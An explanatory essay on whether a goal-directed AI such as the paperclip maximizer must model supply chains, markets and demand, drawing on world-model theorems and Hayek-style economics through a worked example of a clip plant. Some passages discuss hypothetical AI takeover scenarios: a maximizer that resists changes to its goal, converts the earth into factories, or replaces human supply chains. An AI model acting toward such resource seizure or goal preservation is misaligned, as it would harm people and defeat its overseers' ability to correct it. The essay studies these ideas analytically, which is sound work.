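# Whether a Goal-Directed AI Must Model Markets, Supply Chains and Human Demand

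## The question and the example used throughout

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper on how machines far more intelligent than people would differ from earlier technologies. Writers on AI risk have since used it to argue about what such a machine would aim to do. They have written less about the business of making paperclips. A paperclip maker needs wire, electricity, machines, transport and money, and if it sells its clips, it also needs customers. How much would the AI have to know about these things?

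### What the thought experiment was for

Bostrom mentions paperclips twice in his paper. He first argues that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. One could have an arbitrary sole goal, such as manufacturing paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. In the second passage, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In both passages, Bostrom warns that a system does not acquire decent aims just by being capable, so its makers have to get the aims right at the start.

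There is some dispute over who first came up with the example. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the first mention, and adds that he had a different failure in mind, in which the builders ask for something sensible but the AI ends up with a different goal. That difference matters for AI safety but hardly affects the economics, because the machine needs wire however it acquired the goal.

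Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, he notes, since it is good at only one thing. By this definition, the paperclip maximizer is presumably better at purchasing than any human manager, so Bostrom did not need to explain how it learns to make paperclips. Because the example assumes broad knowledge, it can't be cited as evidence that making paperclips requires it.

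Versions of the example with a less capable AI leave more room for the question. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an older wiki entry from the online forum that did much to spread the idea, begins with an AI of roughly human-level general intelligence that might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or begin to manufacture them. Each option involves a different part of the economy. An AI that collects clips has to know where to find them and who will object if it takes them. One that buys clips needs something to sell, such as its own labour, and has to know what clips cost, but doesn't need to know anything about steel. One that manufactures clips has to maintain its supply of wire and power, but can ignore the price of clips unless it plans to sell some.

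The routes also lead into one another. In HackerNoon's parable *(A story that's not actually about AI)*, a maximizer starts by buying clips retail, then buys wholesale, then buys clip futures (contracts for later delivery at a price fixed now), and then buys whole manufacturers. Eventually it brings its suppliers' work in-house and produces food and video games for its own employees. It expands to be more efficient, but every step also gives it another business to run.

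### A plant that makes a million clips a day

Suppose an AI runs a plant that makes 1 million steel clips a day. The plant is invented and the numbers are round. Each clip weighs 1 gram, so the plant uses 1 tonne of wire a day, at $1,000 a tonne. Power, machines, wages, transport and everything else cost another $1,000 a day.

| | Per clip | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Wire | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| All other costs | $0.001 | $1,000 |
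| Total cost | $0.002 | $2,000 |
| Sales | $0.003 | $3,000 |
| Profit | $0.001 | $1,000 |

How much customers matter to the AI depends on its instructions. If its owners tell it to run the plant at a profit, every unsold clip is a small failure. If they tell it only to make as many clips as possible, it has a production goal, meaning a final goal defined only by the amount of some product made. An unsold clip then counts as much as a sold one, and customers matter only because they pay $3,000 a day.

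That is still a strong reason to care about customers. If they all vanished when the plant had $20,000 in the bank, it could run for ten more days at $2,000 a day and make 10 million more clips before stopping. But suppose the $2,000 a day comes from another source, such as a rich eccentric or a share-trading program that the AI runs. Then the plant can run indefinitely while unsold clips pile up in the yard, and the AI can do its job without knowing what a paperclip is for.

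The exact wording of the goal matters less than one might expect. In LessWrong's entry, the AI maximizes the number of clips "in its collection", so each sale reduces its total, whereas Bostrom's machine just manufactures clips. But even the collecting AI should sell, because one clip brings in $0.003, enough to make one and a half new ones. Its collection grows as long as the plant has spare capacity and buyers will pay that price. An AI that can manufacture at these figures also has no reason to buy clips, since $1,000 buys 333,333 at the plant's selling price but makes 500,000 at its production cost.

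Participants in the discussion under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a 2025 essay about economists' habits of thought, disagree about whether the chain must include human customers. One argues that human appetites for films and fast cars are incidental to an economy. On this view, Jeff Bezos founded Amazon to get money for rockets, and AIs could likewise spend on ambitious projects of their own, including galaxy-scale paperclip factories. Another replies that this works for people who spend their own money without expecting a return, but that if every listed company did the same, banks and bondholders would have to revalue everything they hold, causing a collapse. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and for the clip plant the answer depends on whose money the AI is spending. If the owners expect $1,000 a day and get only unsold clips, they will eventually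 stop paying for wire.

### A narrow goal does not mean narrow knowledge

An agent's goal defines what counts as success, but not which facts the agent needs in order to succeed. An agent that only wants paperclips doesn't necessarily know only about paperclips, though it is easy to infer one from the other.

In the email *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004), Yudkowsky defends the claim that a clip maker could do all the learning its task requires while its goal stays the same: "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated." Keith Henson had objected that a machine that starts thinking about what paperclips are used for might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, and finally reconsider whether papers need to be stuck together at all. Yudkowsky replied by asking why any of that should matter to a mind that only wants paperclips.

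For a firm that sells clips, what Henson describes is simply good business, since customers want their papers held together and may not care how. For an agent with a production goal, the same discovery helps to forecast sales and gives no reason to make anything else. (Whether a deep enough grasp of human wishes could change the goal itself is a separate dispute.)

The mathematician Olle Häggström gives the usual vocabulary for this in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else. Some instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Häggström adds that the usefulness of a richer class of instrumental goals depends on the agent's final goal and surroundings. Getting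 a tonne of wire to the factory gate by Monday is an example, and an agent with a narrow final goal can need wide knowledge to achieve instrumental goals like this.

Häggström does not say how wide the AI's knowledge must be, and his argument does not require him to. He is answering two philosophers, Müller and Cannon, who separate general intelligence (human level or better in all relevant respects) from instrumental intelligence (skill at reasoning in the service of whatever goal one has). Häggström observes that a clip maximizer needs only a high enough level of instrumental intelligence, since the term means the ability to achieve goals. This is true, but it does not tell us whether that ability must include an understanding of the steel market. Deep Blue did very well with a narrow goal and narrow knowledge, but playing chess does not involve dealing with suppliers.

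### Three ways to know when the wire will come

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts to achieve a goal. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, given its goal and what it has observed. A world model is information that can be used to predict what follows from each action in each state. The agent may store this information explicitly, or its policy may only imply it.

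The last clause is there because "the AI knows how long wire takes to arrive" can mean quite different things. Suppose delivery takes a week.

The plant's AI might hold an explicit model that includes a record that this supplier takes seven days. The AI could use that record to answer questions, compare suppliers or plan around a holiday.

Or the knowledge might be implicit in behaviour that works. Suppose the AI follows the rule "order more when stock falls to seven tonnes", and the plant uses a tonne a day, so the wire never runs out. The rule does not mention the seven-day delivery time, but anyone who knew that the plant never stopped, and never held more wire than it had to, could work it out from the rule. Some theorems show that success of this sort guarantees a world model under certain conditions. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research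 group AI Impacts imagines an extreme case: a system built from a huge number of reflexes of the form "if X then Y", which tidies a house quite reliably without searching for ways to do so. Grace thinks such a system could achieve its objective within some context, but that one should not expect it to find strange new ways of doing so or to cope in novel circumstances. For example, if the supplier's delivery time went from a week to a month, the seven-tonne rule would leave the plant without wire for about three weeks.

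Or the AI might employ someone who knows, such as a buyer who has dealt with the steel mill for twenty years. It has never asked the buyer about delivery times because the wire is always in stock. Grace points out that owners are normally in this position. A factory's owner uses the intellectual work of the people who built it, even though the information behind that work may not be explicitly available to the owner or to anyone reading the internet.

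The claim that a clip maker "must model its supply chain" may be true in one of these senses and false in another. People who disagree about it do not always say which sense they mean.

### Who holds which view

The most demanding view is that the AI needs detailed knowledge of the economy around it, and so has to be broadly intelligent. Mark Neyer, who worked on data centre reliability at Google, comes closest to arguing for the first half of this view in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (2022). He criticises a mathematical model of how an AI would gather resources. In Neyer's reading, the model assumes that the agent has total knowledge of its universe without having to work for it, that it owns resources but has no body, and that nothing wears out. Without those assumptions, the agent depends on processors, cooling pumps and power stations, all of which break, and on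 the firms that replace them. It needs a map of those dependencies, which takes resources to build and consult, and a mistake in the map could be fatal. Neyer suspects that tracing where one's dependencies end may be computationally intractable. He concludes that a sensible AI would be gentle with the people and firms around it, but he does not conclude that it would be an expert economist.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) provides more general support, drawing on the work of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. On Ashby's account, achieving a goal means keeping many interconnected variables within desirable limits, and in open environments the number of possible outcomes grows explosively as those variables interact. If that is right, the goal "make clips" requires many other things to stay in order, though not necessarily that one mind track them all.

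The opposite view, that the AI needs to know very little because it can rely on prices and feedback, is harder to attribute to anyone in this literature. The closest example is a story by the blogger Mencius Moldbug, which the LessWrong writer jessicata retells in *Non-superintelligent paperclip maximizers are normal*. An alien called Fnargl rules the earth for a thousand years and wants only gold. He is invulnerable and can kill anyone by snapping his fingers, but he has no other powers. He first thinks of enslaving everybody in the gold mines, but miners need porridge and shovels, and would dig faster with mechanical diggers, which somebody has to build. In the story, Fnargl does best by leaving a normal human economy running and taxing it in gold, so he never has to learn how to make a digger.

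The story has two weaknesses as a model for the clip plant. Fnargl starts with absolute power, so nobody can refuse his terms. He also depends on the humans around him for information, and as jessicata notes, they have every incentive to deceive him. She suggests giving him surveillance powers, which amounts to giving him more knowledge. The story makes it plausible that a ruler can get by without technical knowledge, but it does not show that an ordinary firm can get by on prices.

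Others think the AI can acquire whatever it lacks at first, or do without it. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's later book, says that an AI that is very good at AI research might use that ability to build its own social skills. One commenter there suggests that a trading AI that can only buy and sell could grow by investing its money in hired labour. The essay about economists, as the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) relays it, defines "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can do what ambitious human adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. Such an AI can learn the wire trade, but only because the definition guarantees it.

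Hiring and building also have limits. Grace observes that what a person can get out of society depends on being employed, listened to and paid, and that people may choose not to extend those privileges to an AI. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* points out that if the clip maker builds a second, more powerful AI to do what it cannot, it must then control something stronger than itself, which is the same difficulty humans have with the clip maker.

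The sharpest exchange between these camps is in the comments under Neyer's essay. Richard Ngo responds that an AGI could solve most of the problems the essay raises. Donald Hobson says an AI would rely on human-made chips at first but quickly remedy that weakness. Neyer accepts that many of the problems are solvable, but asks what the cheapest solution is and why an AI would risk replacing a global supply chain that already exists and repairs itself. Hobson grants that Neyer's picture of a fragile machine with a rough map "may well be true at boot up". Their disagreement is therefore about how long this early period lasts and how dangerous it is to get through. A third commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, asks how much computing power an AI in one data centre would need just to model the economic constraints on keeping that data centre running. He adds that an AI with a slightly wrong plan for doing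 everything a chip factory requires could act on it, fail, and damage the economy, including the part that supplied its chips.

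## When reaching a goal requires a model of the world

Neyer and his critics disagree about how good a model of the economy an AI would need, but none of them proves that it needs one at all. Attempts to prove this kind of claim go back at least to 1970. The earliest theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 are stronger, but the best known applies to agents that are good at many tasks, and an AI that makes paperclips may be good at only one.

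### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps some quantity steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. At the clip plant, the quantity might be the tonnes of wire in the store, and the regulator is whoever orders more. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to prove that making a model of the system is necessary, which it says people had until then regarded as optional. It says that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure.

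The proof establishes less than this. In the proof, a regulator succeeds if it makes outcomes predictable, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as outcomes become more varied. Suppose that when the mill delivers late, the plant's AI sometimes orders one extra tonne and sometimes two. If the two orders leave different amounts in the store, the outcomes vary more than they have to, so a better regulator exists. If they leave the same amount, the variation does no harm, but a simpler regulator would always place the same order. The best and simplest regulator therefore always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. Conant and Ashby then treat this fixed rule as a model of the system. Their proof assumes that the disturbance and the response together determine the outcome, but a later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, drops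 that assumption.

Such a rule can be almost trivial. Suppose the plant uses seven tonnes a week, the mill never fails, and the AI orders seven tonnes every Monday without looking at anything. The stock follows the same pattern every week, so the theorem counts the AI as a good regulator and its standing order as a "model" of the plant. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), suspects that the original paper has the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has come across. He objects that people who talk about making a model usually mean reconstructing the system's variables. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) agrees that the policy in the theorem could be a constant, and does not treat a policy without randomness as meaningful evidence of a model. The theorem's definition of success is also odd, because a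 plant that never has any wire is perfectly predictable and so counts as well regulated.

Wentworth then repairs the theorem. In his version, an information bottleneck forces the best minimal regulator to build a model internally. The regulator is roughly like a clerk who can leave only a short note for the next shift and doesn't know what that shift will have to decide. The clerk should write down how much wire there is and what is on order, because a list of instructions would be useless if a problem it didn't cover came up. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They rebuild the theorem around how an outside observer can interpret a successful agent, which is a weaker claim than one about a mechanism inside the agent.

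### Brooks and the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). As Richens and colleagues describe it, Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action, without the agent learning an explicit representation of the world. A robot built this way looks to see where a chair is instead of consulting a stored map that may be out of date.

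The clip plant's seven-tonne rule takes the same approach, since the AI just looks at the pile. But the number seven comes from the mill's delivery time, and looking at the pile doesn't reveal when a truck ordered today will arrive. So even if the world is its own best model of the present, it is a poor model of what will happen if the agent acts. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that Brooks's argument doesn't rule out successful systems relying on implicit world models. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is about these implicit models.

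### How an agent's choices reveal its model

Richens and colleagues describe the environment as a set of states and a set of actions. For each state and action, there is a probability P that any given state comes next. In the clip plant, the state might be "seven tonnes in the store, machines working", the action might be "order from the mill", and P would be the chance that the wire arrives within the week. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of these probabilities with a limited error. They assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent always sees which state it is in, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

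The agent's simplest goal is to reach some state, either at once, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot can either repair a faulty machine, which takes many steps, or find an engineer. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely to work, so its choice reveals something about how hard the repair is.

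Competence here means a low failure rate δ. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time, and the same proportion must hold for every goal up to depth n. The theorem also assumes that the agent always takes the same action given the same goal and history. Otherwise, the agent can have any architecture and training, and it need not be rational in the economist's sense.

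The proof uses choices like the robot's to measure P. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the mill is to deliver on time, and can see only what the AI does. The observer gives the AI a goal that involves placing 25 orders in the same circumstances. Before it places them, the AI must take one of two actions. If it takes the first, it achieves the goal only if at most k of the orders arrive on time. If it takes the second, it achieves the goal only if more than k do. The observer repeats this with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes the value of k at which the AI switches from the second action to the first.

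Suppose each order's true chance of arriving on time is 0.8. The chance that more than 19 of the 25 orders arrive on time is 0.62, so at k = 19 the AI should bet on "more". The chance that more than 20 do is 0.42, so at k = 20 it should switch to "at most". The observer divides 20 by 25 and gets 0.8. An AI with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch at 20, because the worse bet there has well under nine-tenths of the better bet's chance of winning. An AI with a failure rate of 0.3 can switch at 20 or 21, so the observer's estimate lies between 0.80 and 0.84.

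If the AI bets well for every k, an observer can recover the delivery probability from its behaviour without looking inside it. This holds whether the AI has a table of delivery times or millions of reflexes, like Grace's imaginary house-tidier.

For the general case, let the AI switch at some number k*. Its failure rate then guarantees that the chance of k* or fewer successes and the chance of k* or more are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 0.47 when δ = 0.1. So k* cannot be far from the middle of the distribution, and a standard inequality (Chebyshev's) converts this into a limit on the error of the estimate:

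error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Making 25 attempts takes a goal of depth 51, because each attempt involves two sub-goals and the opening commitment adds one. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. The observer can therefore place the true chance, 0.5, between roughly 0.39 and 0.61.

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
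|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.9 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.100 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent on goals of depth 501 must have about as good a world model as one that does nine-tenths as well on goals of depth 51. Richens and colleagues stress that, for any failure rate below 1, the model becomes arbitrarily accurate as the goals get deeper. They conclude that an agent cannot be trained to generalize to long tasks without learning a world model. Brooks could reply that he was talking about explicit representations, and as far as I can see the theorem doesn't contradict him on that.

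They also tested the procedure on a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each of 11 levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random action, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. For the most experienced agents, deeper goals reduced the average error from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and it stayed there up to depth 600.

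At every level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's worst-case guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still worked because they did well on average. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an imperfect agent's choices. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment does not test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one, and the evidence for that claim is the theorem's proof.

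### Agents that look one step ahead

The formula gives no useful limit when n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that none exists. An agent can be optimal at every goal that it must achieve with its next action, and its policy may still place no limit on any transition probability.

An agent with an immediate goal only needs to know which action is best. Suppose Mill A delivers on time 90% of the time and Mill B 60%. An AI that wants wire this week orders from A. It would also order from A if the figures were 30% and 20%, so an observer cannot tell from the order which pair of figures is true. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this to a long-standing problem with the good regulator theorem: a trivial or constant policy can be enough for immediate control, but it fails once the agent has to coordinate several steps.

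An AI that considered only today's output could not run every part of a clip plant. It would never order wire, because wire ordered today arrives too late to make today's clips, and it would run the plant at full speed until the wire ran out. The plant's AI therefore has to plan at least as far ahead as the mill's delivery time, but this alone does not make it competent at goals of depth 51.

### How much a single goal reveals

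Richens and colleagues assume an agent that can pursue many different goals on request, but the clip maker has only one goal. Harwood and colleagues ask how much an observer learns about the world from a policy that is optimal for a single reward that depends on the state and adds up over time. "Clips made today" fits this description well.

Their answer is n log m bits, where n is now the number of states, m is the number of actions, and the logarithm is base 2. A policy assigns one action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. If the observer initially knows nothing about the world, each policy is best in an equal share of possible worlds, because swapping the labels on the actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is. Ties are too rare to affect the result. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible worlds to a fraction 1/mⁿ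 of the original range, which provides n log m bits of information.

With 1,000 states and 4 actions, this comes to 2,000 bits. A full description of the same world needs 1,000 × 4 × 999, or roughly 4 million, independent probabilities. (The last factor is 999 because the probabilities of the next states must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others.) The policy contains about one bit for every 2,000 probabilities, which is far too little to specify a full model.

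This result is consistent with the theorem about agents that look one step ahead, even though it covers many of those agents too. In the example of the two mills, suppose the observer starts out thinking that each mill's chance of delivering on time could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Seeing the AI choose Mill A gives the observer one bit of information and raises their average estimate for A from 0.50 to 0.67. But the observer still can't rule out any value for A. Its true chance could be 0.1, for example, if B's is lower.

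The exact figure depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Harwood and colleagues mainly assume a uniform prior, under which every set of transition probabilities is equally likely, and show that the figure also holds for any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabeled. Neither kind of prior fits a real plant very well, because an observer who knows anything about mills already thinks that ordering wire is more likely to bring wire than sweeping the floor is, and so learns less from seeing the AI order it. For other priors, n log m is an upper limit. The proof also requires an optimal policy with no memory and no randomness, in a world where the agent sees everything.

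### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

Real agents often randomize, but they must still learn a model if their failure rate is below one half, as Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Above that rate, an agent could toss a coin for every bet. It would win half the time, which is always at least half as good as the best possible, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below one half, an observer can still recover the probabilities, but less precisely. For P = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

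Cifuentes also uses much simpler goals for agents that do not randomize. The observer can ask the AI to choose between a run of on-time deliveries and a run of late ones, instead of counting successes. If the true chance of an on-time delivery is 0.8, seven in a row (0.21) are slightly more likely than one late delivery (0.20), but eight in a row (0.17) are less likely. If an optimal AI switches its choice between seven and eight, the observer can infer that the chance lies between about 0.80 and 0.81. These simpler goals make it harder to dismiss the theorem as applying only to agents of unlimited versatility, though the agent must still be good at such bets for every transition the observer wants to recover.

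Nayebi relaxes a different assumption and requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of tests. Suppose an agent chooses between two bets with chances of winning of 0.8 and 0.2, and picks the worse one with probability w. Its overall chance of winning is then lower than the best possible by a fraction 0.75w. If that shortfall is at most 0.1, the agent picks the worse bet at most 13% of the time, so an observer who knows how often it picks each bet can tell which one it treats as better.

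Hidden information makes the problem harder. A plant's AI does not see the mill's order book or the state of the roads. Nayebi proves that an agent that cannot see everything needs a kind of memory to do well on tests of prediction. If two histories lead to clearly different futures on those tests, the agent must distinguish them. Seven tonnes in the store looks the same whether a truck is on the way or nothing has been ordered, so an AI that looks only at the pile might order twice.

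Cifuentes's theorem also holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same to it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals in the proof refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent can therefore move at random until it has made all its attempts, and it needs knowledge only for the opening bet. It may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false, and a plant that is supposed to make a million clips a day faces such a penalty.

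Cifuentes adds that the result changes if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every state produces the same observation, the best policy does not depend on the true dynamics, so nobody could recover those dynamics from the policy. Goyal and Yadav show a positive result closer to this case in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must implicitly predict how its observations will develop, if the environment can be reset and the agent probed repeatedly. Nobody can reset the steel market, but the distinction between what the AI observes and what caused it is still useful. If a strike at an iron mine and a new tariff cause the same delays and prices and call for the same orders, the AI can respond to what it sees without knowing which of them happened.

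### What the theorems require of the clip plant

Suppose the plant's AI tracks the stock of wire, in whole tonnes from 0 to 14; whether an order is on its way and, if so, how many days remain until it arrives, from one to seven; and whether the machines are working. There are then 15 × 8 × 2 = 240 possible states. Each day the AI can order wire or not, and service the machines or not, so it has four possible actions. By Harwood and colleagues' measure, an optimal policy for making clips in this environment carries at most 480 bits of information about the environment.

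The AI needs to model only the transitions that could change what it should do. It has to know, at least implicitly, how fast the plant uses wire, how long deliveries take, how often they are late, and whether servicing the machines prevents breakdowns. It has to know these only well enough to choose correctly. If it should keep the same reserve whether the mill delivers on time 90% or 92% of the time, it doesn't need to learn which figure is right to make clips.

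Some business decisions require more precision because they closely resemble the bets in the proof. Suppose the mill offers, for a fee, to pay compensation if more than five of the next 25 deliveries are late. An AI that accepts this offer at good prices and refuses it at bad ones must have a fairly accurate idea of how often the mill is late. An AI that makes many such decisions well, about many suppliers, comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions, at least for those suppliers.

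An agent can meet the theorem's conditions and still ignore rare events. Let the chance of a fire at the mill be 1 in 1,000 each week. At depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the formula allows an error of 0.007, nearly seven times the true probability, so the agent can treat the chance as zero. The formula does not rule out an estimate of zero until the depth reaches about 2,200, which corresponds to 1,110 weekly orders, or 21 years. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that for any finite depth there can be improbable transitions that the agent is not required to learn.

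Whether the AI can ignore the risk of fire depends on the time span of its goal. Suppose a fire would close the plant for good unless it had a second supplier, which would remove the danger completely. An AI that ignores fires would then fail 1.3% of the time if its goal is to keep the plant running for 13 weeks, and 41% of the time if its goal is to keep it running for ten years. If a 10% failure rate is acceptable, it can ignore fires for about two years. An AI that wants to make as many clips as possible over centuries therefore has to account for many unusual supply shocks that a manager planning one quarter ahead could ignore. It doesn't need to know their exact probabilities, though, because a second supplier is worth having whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100.

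These theorems do not imply that the AI must model the whole economy. They take the list of states as given and show only that an agent must know what its goals test. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish between internal states that its goals never test. An agent would need a model of the entire world economy if the list of states described that economy and the agent had to succeed at every multi-step goal that could be stated in terms of those states. A production goal does not require this. The price of coffee, for example, does not belong among the 240 states unless it affects the wire or the machines.

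The list can still be too short. If deliveries are late whenever the railway is on strike, but the AI does not track strikes, the mill's chance of delivering on time will seem to vary for no reason. The AI will do better if it adds the railway to its list. It can add more of the economy to its model in this way, one cause at a time, but only as long as the improvement in output from each addition outweighs the resources needed to track it.

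An agent may need to know more about the world to adapt to changes in it than to pursue new goals. Richens and colleagues draw this contrast between their theorem, which covers new goals, and an earlier one by Richens and Everitt (2024), which covers changes in the environment. An agent that adapts to such changes must also know which of two things that happen together causes the other. In ordinary weeks, the clip maker may need to know only that late deliveries and high prices tend to come together. If the government then caps the price of wire, the clip maker also needs to know whether high prices were causing the delays or the reverse.

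The theorems also fit a real plant only loosely. They assume that probabilities stay fixed, but suppliers change. The original theorem also assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state, which a bankrupt plant cannot do. Richens and colleagues expect more realistic environments to demand even more of an agent, and say that an agent that cannot feasibly learn a model in advance will have to do some of its learning by acting. They also note that although the agent's policy contains a model, the agent may not use it to plan, and that the theorem does not settle what the agent "knows" in any deeper sense.

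What counts as the agent also matters. If an experienced buyer does all the ordering, the AI and the buyer together may pass every test about delivery times, including those the AI alone would fail.

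## Markets and finance: what prices tell a producer

A paperclip plant also depends on people it doesn't employ. One may know that an iron mine has flooded, and another that a carmaker is about to order more steel. Neither will tell the plant's AI, which will see only that wire costs more. What else, if anything, does the AI need to know to run the plant?

### Hayek's tin

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning and stressed local knowledge, the knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place that people on the spot have and often never write down. A shipper, for instance, knows which steamers will sail half empty. Nobody can collect all of this in one office, so the people on the spot have to make the decisions. But distant events affect those decisions too, and Hayek asked how much a human manager has to know about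 them.

Hayek argues that producers mostly need to know prices, and he compares a producer to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. In his example, either somebody finds a new use for tin or a source of tin disappears. People who use tin don't need to know which happened, only that tin is now worth more elsewhere, so they should use less of it. The few people who know about the shortage directly will act on it, and the effect will spread to tin's substitutes and to the substitutes for those, though almost nobody involved knows the cause.

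The same reasoning works for wire. If wire rises from $1,000 to $1,500 a tonne, a clip costs $0.0025 to make and the plant still earns $500 a day. At $2,000 a tonne the profit disappears, so an AI that has to run the plant at a profit needs to check whether wire costs less than that. If the AI instead has a production goal and a fixed $2,000 a day to spend, the rise to $1,500 cuts its daily output to 800,000 clips, assuming that its other costs fall in proportion to output. For today's decision, the AI can leave the mine and the carmaker off its list of states and include only the price of wire.

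Markets also reduce how much the AI has to know about its own future. Hayek points out that even a highly mechanised plant keeps going because it can buy roof tiles, stationery and many other supplies when it unexpectedly needs them. The AI doesn't have to predict a roof leak if it can always buy tiles nearby.

### How few numbers a market can work with

Hayek offered no proof, but Leonid Hurwicz made the idea precise in 1960. *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (Mount and Reiter, 1974) summarises and extends his approach. Each participant starts out knowing only its own tastes, resources and technology, and the participants exchange messages until they settle on who gets what. The outcome must be efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Hurwicz showed that no process that meets these conditions for the same range of economies can use fewer numbers in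 its messages than competitive markets do. Mount and Reiter reached roughly the same result without requiring the messages to be lists of numbers.

According to Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, a competitive market with K traders and L goods needs K(L − 1) numbers to describe its prices and trades. For 1,000 traders and 100 goods, that is 99,000 numbers. Of these, 99 are prices, measured in units of the hundredth good, and the other 98,901 describe trades. The remaining trades can be worked out from these, because purchases must equal sales and all traders must pay for what they buy. Each trader needs to know only the 99 prices and its own wants, whereas a full description of everyone's wants could take an unlimited quantity of numbers.

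Jordan also proves that competition is the only process that reaches this minimum, provided that no trader ends up worse off than it began and that the messages meet some technical conditions. But he describes a rival process that needs only one more number per trader than competition. It maximises a particular measure of social welfare and needs KL numbers, or 100,000 in this example.

These theorems have conditions that a clip plant may not meet. They cover people who trade goods that already exist, although *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the result to economies with production. That extension requires production to be convex, which rules out the economies of scale that arise when a plant must buy a whole machine before it can make one clip. Mount and Reiter also need a continuity condition, because otherwise traders could encode many numbers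 in the digits of a single number. The count covers only the messages needed to confirm that a set of prices balances the market, and finding those prices can take much longer.

### Machines that are useful only together

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, drop the assumption that goods are divisible and preferences are well behaved. They assume that participants know their own valuations, can compensate one another in money, and communicate honestly. Any communication that finds the most valuable allocation must then also reveal prices that support it. The result gives Hayek only limited support, because the prices may differ from buyer to buyer and there may have to be one for every possible bundle of goods.

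For example, a cutting machine and a bending machine might be worth $100,000 to the clip plant as a pair and nothing separately. A rival would pay $60,000 for either one but has no use for a second. The plant should get both, because it values the pair at more than the rival would pay. Each machine must cost at least $60,000 to keep the rival from wanting one, but then the pair costs at least $120,000 and the plant won't buy it. No pair of separate prices works, so the seller also has to quote a price for the bundle.

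With L items there are 2ᴸ − 1 bundles, which is more than a billion for 30 items. Nisan and Segal say that communicating so many numbers is beyond any human or machine. A modern computer could communicate a billion, but 60 items would require more than a billion billion, and somebody would still have to work out what each bundle is worth. Accepting less than the best allocation doesn't help much, because guaranteeing more than half of the possible value between two bidders still requires a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items.

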